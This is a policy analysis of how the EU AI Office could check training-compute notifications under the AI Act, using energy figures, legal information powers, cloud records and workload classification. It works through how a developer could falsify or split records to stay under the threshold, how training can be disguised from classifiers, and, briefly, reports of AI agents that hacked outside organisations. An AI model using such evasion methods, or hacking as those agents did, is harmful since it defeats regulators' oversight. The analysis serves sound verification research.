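Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could make its own estimate from the energy used in training. Dividing the energy by the power per chip gives chip-hours, which the regulator can then put into the hardware-based formula. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 10,080 megawatt-hours would match the invented run's 7.2 million chip-hours.

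An energy estimate has a wider margin of error than the developer's own hardware-based estimate. For the same 10,080 megawatt-hours, a draw of 1.2 to 1.6 kilowatts per chip and utilisation of 35% to 45% would give 7.9 × 10^24 to 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. The energy estimate also isn't fully independent, because both methods need the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. Energy data can confirm how many chips ran and for how long, but not how efficiently they trained the model.

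A developer's energy figure can help check its declared chip-hours only if the energy was measured. When a developer doesn't know its energy consumption, the AI Act lets it derive a figure from the computational resources used. If the developer does this by multiplying its declared chip-hours by a standard power rating, dividing the energy figure by the same rating returns the declared chip-hours.

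The greenhouse gas emissions Meta published for its Llama 3.1 models appear to be the chip-hours multiplied by a constant, so they add no evidence about how long the chips ran. Meta's model card lists 8,930 tons for the 405B model, 2,040 for the 70B and 420 for the 8B. For all three, Meta uses the H100's peak power capacity of 700 watts. Multiplying chip-hours by 700 watts gives each model's energy use, which is about 21,600 megawatt-hours for the 405B. Dividing emissions by energy use gives about 0.41 tons per megawatt-hour for every model.

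Developers can also differ in what they count as energy consumption. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the same Llama run would have used about 43,000 megawatt-hours, twice the figure for the chips alone. The *Model Documentation Form* has a field for the method of measurement, so a verifier can look there for what the total covers before comparing it with other figures.

Developers that rent their chips may have no energy figure. They can enter "N/A" if they lack critical information from a compute or hardware provider, as long as they disclose what kind of information is missing. The AI Office may then have no energy figure to check the training run against, even though a cloud company holds records of it.

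### A falsified file that passes

Suppose the developer of the invented run decides to hide it. The developer reports the model's size, training time and utilisation truthfully, but gives roughly half the true number of chips and tokens.

| | True file | Falsified file |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 H100s | 2,450 H100s |
| Training time | 60 days | 60 days |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Parameters | 110 billion | 110 billion |
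| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 7.6 trillion |
| Hardware-based estimate | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Architecture-based estimate | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Energy at 1.4 kilowatts per chip | 10,080 MWh | 4,940 MWh |

Both methods now give half the threshold. They differ by less than 0.2%, compared with almost 4% in the true file, so the false documents are more consistent than the true ones. The energy figure agrees too, because the developer calculated it from the false number of chips. There would be no notification to examine, so the AI Office would see these figures only if it asked for the technical documentation, which an open-source developer below the threshold may not have to keep.

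The check would still have flagged a less careful developer. If the company had cut the chips to 2,450 but left the tokens at 15 trillion, the implied utilisation would have been 79%, close to the practical ceiling and far above what large runs achieve. If it had cut only the tokens, the implied utilisation would have been just under 20%. The estimates differ by only a factor of two in each case, and neither result would prove fraud. But either would give a verifier good reason to ask for the underlying records.

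Requiring both estimates forces a dishonest developer to falsify more documents and keep them consistent. Erben and colleagues argue that under-reporting becomes harder with each additional estimation method that agrees with the others. But they concede that the approach would not detect fraudulent reporting, because the regulator can only compare what the developer discloses. They write that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

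A developer may find it easier to leave out a whole training stage than to invent numbers. If later training made up 20% of the total, the developer could describe pre-training truthfully and omit about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, along with its chips and data. The two estimates would agree just as well, and every number in the file would be true. On the same 5,000 chips, the missing stage would have taken about two weeks. The form offers a small clue, because developers state the period their training time covers and the model's release date. A long gap between the two is a reason to ask what happened in between, although testing and commercial planning can also explain it.

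### Which figures an outsider can check

The parameter count is the easiest input to check for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. A verifier can count the parameters in the files, and the configuration usually shows which parts of a mixture-of-experts model process each token. From these, the verifier can calculate the number of operations per token to within a few per cent. This check would confirm the 110 billion parameters given in the falsified file, since the developer had no need to change that figure. For a closed model, the AI Office would have to rely on the developer or obtain access to the model.

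A verifier can't tell from a model's parameters how many tokens the developer trained it on. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the shortcut formula to ten models from other developers, which is possible only because their token counts are available. A verifier can't infer the count from the model's size either, because the ratio of tokens to parameters varies widely. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, while a model with 1.17 billion parameters in the *ÜberWeb* comparison was trained on 28 trillion tokens, or about 24,000 per parameter. For the invented run, the true file gives 136 tokens per parameter and the false one gives 69, and neither ratio would stand out. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute may attract suspicion, but a verifier can't work out its token count from test scores.

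An outsider checking chips, hours and utilisation has only the developer's figures and its other statements. Companies sometimes announce the size of a cluster or describe a run in a technical paper, and a conflict with those figures would be useful evidence. But an announcement about a 20,000-chip cluster would not show that a particular model used 5,000 chips instead of 2,450. Erben and colleagues recommend hardware-based measurement as the main method for regulators, partly because compute providers could help confirm rough estimates. Without that help, the AI Office has to press the developer for more detailed records and look for contradictions in them.

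## What information the AI Office can demand, and from whom

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand records from developers rather than only request them. This power probably extends to a developer's own cloud contracts, invoices and usage reports. These documents come from the cloud company, so they are harder for the developer to falsify than its own logs. But the AI Office cannot demand them from the cloud company, so it sees only what the developer passes on.

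### Who must answer a request

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request information from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". It can ask for the documentation that the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, which set out the duties for general-purpose models and the extra duties for systemic-risk models, and for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. The duty to notify is in Article 52, so the Commission will often have to rely on this second category when it asks about a notification.

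The AI Office can request information from the provider of any general-purpose model, including one that the provider considers to be below the threshold. It can therefore question a company that has never notified it of anything. An open-source developer that is exempt from keeping technical documentation would still have to answer a request for additional information.

It is less clear whether the Commission can use Article 91 to request information about a model still in training. A developer could argue that it is not yet a provider because it has not placed the model on the market. But the duty to notify often arises before release, and a developer already bound by that duty would have a weak argument that Article 91 does not apply to it.

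The Commission can send a request without suspecting a breach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, confirms that the Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs information for its own work.

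### Can a request cover cloud contracts and invoices?

The wording of Article 91 supports such a request. The first category of information it covers is limited to documentation "drawn up by the provider", but the second has no such limit, so it can include an invoice that a developer received from a cloud company.

Cloud records can also help show whether a developer met its duty to notify. Bills put an upper bound on the compute the developer could have used, and contract dates help establish when it committed the chips, and so whether it notified in time.

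A developer might object that its contracts contain the cloud company's business secrets. When the European Commission opens proceedings, its implementing regulation protects the confidential information of any person or company. It also requires the Commission to inform the "originators" of documents that others may gain access to them. These rules imply that the file can contain papers other than the developer's own. The AI Office could also let the developer black out prices, since it needs only the quantities and dates.

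The main limit on what the AI Office can demand is that the information must be necessary. If a developer has notified a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and does not contest the classification, the AI Office would struggle to justify demanding every cloud invoice, because even a large error would leave the model above the threshold. If the developer had instead declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold within the Commission's 30% margin, and the invoices could help to establish which.

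The AI Office will find it harder to show that a request is necessary when a developer has falsified its file well, as in the invented run, where no figure looks suspicious. The developer could say that its documentation already provides what the AI Office needs. The AI Office could reply that the test is whether it needs the information to assess compliance, not whether it suspects a breach, and that it cannot assess compliance from the developer's own figures alone. The AI Office's reading seems better, but it would justify asking almost every developer for its bills, and a court might want a more specific reason.

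A narrow request would be easier to defend. It could cover one model and the months in which the developer trained it, and ask for:

- a list of every company that supplied chips, including companies in the same group
- the contracts and order forms that fix the number and type of chips
- monthly invoices and usage reports
- a statement that the list is complete.

The last item matters because a developer can easily leave out a document. If it also signs a false statement that nothing is missing, it has supplied incorrect information, and the Commission can fine it for that.

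### What the bills would add

The falsified file implies about 3.5 million chip-hours, but the real run used 7.2 million. If the developer rented all its chips from one cloud company, complete and genuine invoices would reveal the lie. To keep its story consistent, the developer would have to alter the invoices, and the cloud company holds the originals.

Splitting the order would make concealment much easier. If the developer rented 2,450 chips from one company and 2,550 from another, it could hand over every document from the first and none from the second. The documents it handed over would all be genuine and would match the falsified file exactly.

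The AI Office could look for signs of the missing contract in the developer's accounts. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, the whole run costs €14.4 million and the declared part about €7.1 million. The other €7.3 million must appear in the developer's spending. A payment that large to a second cloud company would stand out in a small company's accounts, but a developer that spends billions a year on compute could easily have recorded it as spending on other work.

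| Record | What it can show | Weakness when the developer supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or order form | Chips reserved, and when | Other contracts may exist |
| Invoice | Chip-hours paid for | May include idle time and other projects |
| Downloaded usage report | Chip-hours by date and type of chip | The developer can edit the file |
| Accounts and payment records | Total spending on each supplier | Prices and prepayments blur the link to chip-hours |
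| Job scheduler logs | Which training job used which chips | Only the developer holds them |
| Machine-level monitoring | How busy the chips were | The developer may have no copy |

As the last row shows, a developer can normally obtain its invoices and usage reports, but the cloud company may keep detailed hardware data for its own purposes. Article 91 requires the developer to "supply the information requested" and does not mention records that the developer would first have to request from a supplier. The AI Office could argue that a developer must ask for data its contract entitles it to, but it could not blame the developer if the cloud company lawfully refused or had already deleted the data. Article 91 also does not let the AI Office order anyone to preserve records.

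The European Commission's implementing regulation requires a qualified electronic signature, the most secure type under EU law, on documents sent digitally. If the developer signs the submission, the signature identifies the developer and protects the documents from later changes. It cannot show whether the attached papers are genuine, for example whether an invoice is the one the cloud company issued.

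### Evaluating the model under Article 92

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office may do this to assess the provider's compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk class. For a model that its developer says is below the threshold, the AI Office therefore has to request information first and be able to explain why the answers were insufficient.

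The Commission can request access through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, access may also cover the model's weights (its parameters) and "the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model". It may include every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of what the evaluators do, so the developer need not learn which files they examined.

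Hosting a model means running it for users, which is separate from training it. The developer may have trained the model on one cluster and now run it on another, and a different customer may already be using the chips that trained it. Inspecting the hosting infrastructure months later would therefore give little evidence of how many chips were used in training.

Source code and weights are more useful. During training, developers usually save checkpoints, snapshots of the model that let them restart after a failure. A full checkpoint often records how many steps the training software has completed, and the configuration files show how many tokens it processes per step. If the invented run processed 15 million tokens per step, its final checkpoint would record about a million steps, whereas the falsified token count would correspond to about 507,000. The configuration may also show how many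 chips the software divided the work among.

The developer keeps these records and could still alter them, but it would have to change the code, checkpoints and logs consistently, in systems its engineers use every day. This is much harder than changing a token count and a chip count on a form.

Employee-level access might also let an evaluator see data held by the cloud company. Some employees can log in to the developer's cloud account and see its past usage and bills. An evaluator who did the same would see figures from the cloud company's own systems instead of a downloaded file that the developer could have edited. The developer could still hide a second account or a second supplier, and the account might no longer show usage from several years ago.

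It is uncertain whether Article 92 lets the AI Office see a developer's billing page. The article covers access to the model, and a developer could argue that a billing page is not part of one. The AI Office could reply that the evaluation is meant to assess compliance, that the list in Article 2 is not exhaustive, and that the developer must give access to all elements of the model necessary for that purpose. For billing data, the developer's argument is stronger because of the phrase "elements of the model". The AI Office would do better to request a live demonstration of the account as additional information under Article 91, and to keep Article 92 for code and checkpoints.

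The European Commission's implementing regulation also lets the Commission set how and for how long a company shares information in "real or near real-time". It creates no new duty to share it. But if the AI Office could show that it needed ongoing figures for a training run approaching 10^25 FLOP, a feed from the developer's cloud account would be technically possible.

Staff time is also limited. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office* that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, who could do much of the work on code and logs.

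### Inspections under Article 75a

Besides general-purpose models, the AI Act regulates AI systems, the products that companies build on such models. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) made the AI Office the only supervisor of certain AI systems and, in a new Article 75a, gave it stronger powers over them. With some exceptions, these are systems built on a model from the same developer or another company in its group. ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own models, is an example. The article also covers AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

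For these systems, the AI Office can send a simple request or a binding decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but it may not answer falsely. The Office's officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal records. The Office can also order a company to retain documents. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, a report on the negotiations between EU governments, likened the inspection powers to those in competition law.

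A company that only rents out chips is not subject to these powers, which apply to "operators". The annotated *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the Act's definition of an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A cloud company might be a distributor if it sells access to another developer's AI system, or a deployer if it uses one in its business, but neither role would normally bring it under these powers. According to the European Parliament and Council's text, the AI Office supervises the providers of the listed systems, and supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

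Inspections have similar limits. Officials may enter the premises, land or property of "the operator concerned". This may cover servers that a developer owns in a leased hall, but not chips that it rents by the hour from someone else. Officials cannot inspect a data centre in Texas, whoever owns it. Inspecting a developer's office in Dublin could still be useful, because officials may examine relevant data stored in any medium. They could ask staff to open the company's cloud account and explain the figures.

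The larger difficulty is that inspections under Article 75a serve the supervision of AI systems, while the duty to notify concerns a model. The two overlap in at least one place, because the technical documentation for a high-risk AI system must describe the computational resources used to develop it. But for an ordinary chatbot, the AI Office would struggle to explain how a question about training compute relates to the system's compliance.

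Information the AI Office properly obtains in a system case may still help in a case about a model. The European Parliament and Council's text restricts its use to "the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act as a whole. If officials investigating a chatbot came across a contract for 5,000 chips, that restriction would not stop them from following up with a request under Article 91. Opening a system case as a pretext to find the contract would be much riskier, because the developer could challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

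At the AI Office's request, a national authority may carry out "any investigation, inspection or other fact-finding measure" in its own territory, using its powers under national law. If that law allowed the authority to question third parties, it might be able to question a cloud company there. But this provision would be a weak legal basis for checking a notification, because it is part of an article about AI systems, and the recitals of the Digital Omnibus confirm that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models.

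### The Digital Services Act reaches third parties

The EU had already given the Commission power to question outside companies in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms. Under Article 67, the Commission can question very large platforms and search engines, as well as any other person or company, acting in the course of business, that may reasonably be aware of information about a suspected breach. It can do this by simple request or by binding decision. If a cloud company stored data relevant to a platform's suspected breach, the Commission could ask it directly.

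Article 91 of the AI Act has no equivalent phrase. The EU adopted the AI Act two years after the Digital Services Act, and in 2026 it changed the AI Office's powers over AI systems without adding third parties to Article 91, so it is hard to argue that the omission was an oversight the Commission can correct by interpretation. A recital of the AI Act mentions investigations by "requesting documentation and information" without naming who must supply it, but the same sentence limits these investigations to the powers provided for in the Act (SpringLex, 2024).

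The Commission also cannot use the equivalent power in the Digital Services Act, because that power applies to suspected breaches of that Act, and failing to notify a model is not one. For services subject to both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, such as an AI system within a very large search engine, the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's Digital Omnibus allow the authorities to use information obtained under one Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

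| Power | Who must answer | Subject | Access to a cloud company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 request | Provider of the general-purpose model | Its compliance with the AI Act | Copies that the developer holds, and perhaps those it can obtain |
| Article 92 evaluation | Provider of the general-purpose model | The model, if information under Article 91 is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks | Possibly through the developer's own cloud account |
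| Article 75a request or inspection | Providers of certain AI systems, and deployers in the same group | Compliance of those systems | Copies found at the developer |
| Digital Services Act, Article 67 | Very large platforms and search engines, and other businesses with relevant information | Suspected breaches of that Act | Direct, but not for checking an AI Act notification |

### When a cloud company also develops models

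Google and Amazon both develop general-purpose models and rent chips to other developers. The AI Office can send such a company a request under Article 91, but the records it can obtain depend on whose model it is investigating.

When the company trained the model in its own data centres, the AI Office can ask for more than a developer with rented chips would usually have. The company may hold scheduling logs, hardware monitoring data, a chip inventory and electricity readings, and it cannot claim that a supplier withheld them. These records would allow a much more detailed check, though not an independent one. The company may have no invoices, because one department allocated the chips to another.

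Large companies often divide their business among legal entities, so one subsidiary may provide the model while another owns the data centres. Article 91 refers to "the provider", whereas the Digital Omnibus expressly included companies in the same group when it set out the AI Office's role for AI systems. The subsidiary that provides the model might therefore claim that it does not hold its sister company's records. The claim would be unconvincing if the two shared staff and systems, but the text does not rule it out.

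Suppose that company A has its own model and also rents 5,000 chips to company B. The AI Office suspects that B used the chips to train a model above the threshold. Because A is a model provider, the Office can request information from it, but only information necessary to assess A's own compliance. A's records of B's training are not necessary for that purpose, so A does not have to provide them.

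There are two narrow exceptions. If A commissioned the model from B and marketed it under its own name, A would be the provider and would have to account for the training. If A modified B's model, A's knowledge of B's compute could matter under the one-third rule, and A's billing records for B might be relevant to A's own compliance.

### The first requests in August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that this happened on 24 August 2026 and that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

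Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says that the Commission sent the letters later, on 1 September, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) appeared on that day. The likely explanation is that the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing on 1 September, as reported in a Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). 24 August is more credible, because two news reports had already described the requests by 26 August.

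Borak (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. The Commission did not name the companies. Euractiv reported the same number, but as the number of companies that had received questions about copyright. According to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, some developers of the "most advanced" models also received questions about safety and security. She said that not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

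The security questions concerned how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure against theft by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators receive, how developers handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

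None of these accounts mentions training compute, cloud records or a dispute over whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Borak lists "how they train their models" among the subjects, which probably refers to the copyright questions about training data. The accounts describe the letters' topics but do not reproduce their text, so a question about compute could have gone unreported.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so it must have decided beforehand which companies belonged in that group. If it relied on notifications, a developer that had wrongly failed to notify would have received a letter without these questions. Mätzler also writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk themselves.

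In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the article, says that the AI Office sent formal requests after it judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and the security changes they had made. If the AI Office doubted a compute figure, it could similarly start with the notification, then formally request contracts and invoices if the developer's explanation was not enough.

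## Obtaining cloud records by consent

The AI Office cannot order a cloud company to hand over records about a customer, but the company may provide them voluntarily. A cloud attestation is a signed statement by a compute provider about what a customer rented or ran. It would give the AI Office a figure that did not come from the developer. For the invented run, an attestation would contradict the falsified file, but it could not show whether the run passed 10^25 FLOP.

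The idea goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argued that compute providers could help regulators check on AI developers, much as banks help enforce money-laundering rules, and that the law should require this. Erben and colleagues, whose study Heim co-wrote, add a voluntary version, in which regulators encourage model providers to request cloud data as proof of compliance and cloud companies remain free to refuse. They suggest it because compulsion would be difficult when about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on other governments, and neither is necessary if a cloud company signs a statement voluntarily.

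### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies collect data about their customers' machines to send bills, find faults and run their services efficiently. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers in late 2023 and early 2024, and found that the providers often already recorded how busy the machines were and how they communicated.

| Record | Do cloud companies collect it? | What it can show | Can a customer disguise it? |
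|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and network ordered | Yes | Whether the customer could train a large model | Hardly or not at all |
| Hours in use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw | Some do | When the chips were working hard | Yes, at substantial cost |
| Traffic between machines | Some do | Which chips worked on the same job | Yes, perhaps at substantial cost |
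| Chip activity and memory traffic | Some do | Steady work, typical of training, or variable work, typical of serving users | Yes, perhaps at substantial cost |
| Counts of operations by number format | Rarely for a single customer | The number of operations performed | Yes, perhaps at moderate cost |
| Code, data and training settings | No | The model's design and the data used | Unclear |

Some of these records depend on the type of rental. On "bare-metal" machines, the customer runs all the software, so the cloud company has difficulty reading chip activity or operation counts. It still controls the network, so it can see which machines exchange data. This helps because the chips in a large training run have to share results constantly. If 5,000 chips exchanged data in a steady pattern for two months, they were probably working on one job, and a developer would struggle to explain why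 its file mentions only 2,450 of them.

Cloud companies also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the training. Two clusters training a model together would exchange data throughout the run. But a developer could do the first half of the training with one cloud company and the second half with another, and move the model only once. At about 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of the invented model would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which is easy to overlook among a large customer's ordinary transfers.

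Like a bill, none of these records identifies the model that came out of the training.

### What 7.2 million chip-hours can prove

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating a customer's compute from such records. The simplest method multiplies the chip-hours on the bill by the chip's peak speed. For the invented run, this gives:

7.2 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP

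This is the most operations the chips could have performed with 16-bit numbers. To reach 10^25 FLOP, they needed an average utilisation of 39%. The developer expected 40% while the chips were training, or 38.6% if the same work took the full 60 days. These figures fall on either side of 39%, so the bill is not enough to establish whether the run reached the threshold. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the same bill is consistent with any total from 5.1 × 10^24 to 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP.

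A bill is more informative when the rental is much smaller or much larger.

| H100 chip-hours spent on one model | Result for 16-bit training |
|---|---|
| Under 2.8 million | Below the threshold even at peak speed |
| 2.8 to 4.7 million | Above the threshold only if utilisation exceeded 60% |
| 4.7 to 14 million | Could be on either side |
| Over 14 million | Above the threshold at any usual utilisation |

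The bill does not show which number format the developer used. If the developer trained entirely with 8-bit numbers, all the figures in the table would halve, and the invented run would have crossed the threshold at only about 20% utilisation.

Counting the operations on the chips would remove the need to assume a utilisation rate, but the count would include work that the Commission's guidelines exclude, such as calculations that developers repeat to save memory. If a developer repeated the whole forward pass, the chips would perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The counters would show 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP for a run with a legal total of 9.9 × 10^24. If a cloud company reported this figure without explaining it, a developer below the threshold would appear to have broken the rules.

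The bill is far more useful against the falsified file. The 2,450 chips in that file account for 3.5 million chip-hours, so the developer has to explain the other 3.7 million on the bill. It could say that it used them for exploratory research or for answering users' questions, which are both common uses of rented chips and don't count towards the threshold. To test that explanation, the AI Office would need to know what kind of work the chips were doing.

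### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means identifying the type of work chips are doing from outside signs such as power use and network traffic. During training, chips typically calculate, exchange results and repeat the cycle, often about once a second. Work for users is less regular because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

When Heim and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, classifiers had reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads on a research dataset. They warned that real cloud customers use more varied software and hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

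Researchers have since obtained better results, at least on small numbers of chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested up to eight chips at a time, using basic readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at identifying training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. With that false-alarm rate, a cloud company that checked 1,000 jobs unrelated to training would flag about 30, so it should ask the customer for an explanation before it certifies anything.

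Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electricity drawn by a single H200, a successor to the H100, with a probe clamped around its power cables. From five-second recordings, they separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training as serving in four ways. Their classifier still recognised three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, without having seen the one being tested. The fourth mixed ordinary serving with updates to a small set of added parameters, and the classifier detected it only 48% to 88% of the time until they added a rule to detect a brief dip in power.

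The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, a developer that disguised the invented run would need 10 million to 23 million chip-hours instead of 7.2 million. The disguise could make the work look less like training, but it would also increase the developer's cloud bill.

A probe on every chip would be impractical for most cloud attestations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single meter for a whole facility. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second. In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also trigger a detection, and they had no measurements from a real facility with many chips.

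In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor that learned from a reference recording of a chip's declared, permitted work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recording windows that contained prohibited training. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the reference recording, the monitor could miss later training and show no sign of a fault. A cloud company that relied on its customer's examples of "normal serving" would face the same problem.

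For the falsified file, classification could refute the claim that the missing 3.7 million chip-hours went on serving users. It would help much less if the developer said they went on experiments, because experiments often involve training too. Network records would be better evidence against that claim, because they could show that a single job occupied all 5,000 chips for eight weeks, rather than a series of small experiments. Classification can also err in the developer's favour, because generating private synthetic data, or answers for reinforcement learning, counts towards the threshold but looks much like serving users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart as the two converge.

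### Four routes to a statement

The simplest route is for the developer to ask its cloud company for a statement, as Erben and colleagues suggest. The developer knows which companies it used and can release them from their duty of confidentiality. But it also chooses which companies to ask and which months the statement covers, and it can withhold an unfavourable statement. It would be better for the cloud company to send the statement directly to the AI Office, with a copy to the developer. If the cloud company signed it with a qualified electronic signature, the AI Office could verify who issued it, which it cannot do for an invoice forwarded by the developer.

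A cloud company could also approach the AI Office on its own initiative or answer an informal question from it, but confidentiality is a serious obstacle. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies share customer records when they have to, for example in response to an enforceable government request. An informal question from the AI Office is not enforceable, so a cloud company that answered it without the customer's consent could breach its contract.

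The European Commission's implementing regulation may also discourage cloud companies from volunteering records. A company that voluntarily supplies documents for fine proceedings against a developer agrees that the Commission may give the developer's side access to them. The Commission can black out business secrets in the developer's own copy, but outside lawyers and experts working for the developer can normally see the full version. A cloud company should therefore send an extract that covers only the customer in question.

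An independent auditor could protect both companies' secrets more fully by comparing the cloud company's billing system with the developer's job records and giving the AI Office only the totals and any discrepancies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Lifland wants to make it possible to slow AI development, but such an audit could also help check a notification.

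The choice of auditor would matter. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate models, it considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with the developer during at least the previous 12 months. The AI Office could apply the same tests to auditors, and extend them to ties with the cloud company. A loose precedent is the US Department of Commerce's approval of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal as security consultant for a deployment of AI chips at KAUST, a Saudi university, according to the firm's *Verifying The Stack* (2026). That role does not involve certifying training compute, and the firm has a commercial interest in this kind of work.

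The most promising route is a clause in the cloud contract that requires the cloud company to keep the relevant records for several years and to issue a statement to the AI Office on request. A developer has more bargaining power to obtain this clause before it signs for 5,000 chips than after it has used them. The Code of Practice could ask its signatories to include the clause in their contracts. The Code binds neither cloud companies nor developers that have not signed it, but the clause would bind the cloud company.

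A contract could also establish what the developer intended to do. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies ask customers with very large rentals to declare their plans, compare these declarations with the results of automated classification, and follow up where the result is uncertain. If the developer had declared in advance that all 5,000 chips would train one model, it could hardly claim that half of them had been serving users.

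As of early December 2026, no cloud company is publicly known to have attested to training compute for an AI Act notification, though some may have done so in confidence. The recent proposals recommend that AI companies begin audited compute reporting.

### What an attestation should contain

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a detailed format for compute reports. For each piece of work, AI companies would log its type, the chip type, the chip-hours and the time period. They would also estimate how much compute stood idle, and publish the totals with an estimate of the error. This format covers all of a company's compute use. An attestation for a notification could be shorter, but would need at least the following.

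| Content | Entry for the invented run | Why the AI Office needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, including all accounts and group companies | The developer and its subsidiaries | To find chips rented through another account |
| Period covered | From the first reservation to the model's release | To include later training as well as the main run |
| Type and number of chips, by date | 5,000 H100s for 60 days | To calculate the maximum compute |
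| Chip-hours reserved and chip-hours idle | 7.2 million reserved, with idle time listed separately | To avoid treating every paid hour as training |
| Largest group of chips working together, with dates | 5,000 | To test a claim that the chips ran separate experiments |
| Type of work, if classified | Training, serving or unknown, with the error rate | To test the developer's account of the remaining hours |
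| Operations and number formats, if measured | The count and what it includes | To replace an assumed utilisation |
| Large transfers to other sites | Dates and volumes | To find training split between clusters |
| Subcontracted chips | None, or a list of suppliers | To find hours that another company supplied |
| Financial ties with the customer | Shares, loans or revenue agreements | To judge the cloud company's independence |
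| Sources, gaps and record retention | Billing system, monitoring system, date of deletion | To allow a later check |

An authorised person at the cloud company should sign the statement and say which parts the company measured itself and which came from the customer. They should also say what the company did not measure. Otherwise, a utilisation figure copied from the customer would look like independent evidence.

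The developer would also report how it divided the chip-hours between the notified model, other models, experiments, serving users and idle time. The parts would have to add up to the cloud company's total. An honest account of the hypothetical run would assign about 6.95 million chip-hours to the main run and about 250,000 to idle time. To match the falsified file, the developer would have to put more than half of the total under other headings.

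Dean and Larsen suggest testing such headings by having companies describe a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. If the AI Office or an auditor sampled the jobs behind the missing 3.7 million chip-hours this way, most of the selections would lead to the hidden half of the training run. The sample should come from the cloud company's records wherever possible, because a developer that drew up its own list of jobs could leave out the hidden half.

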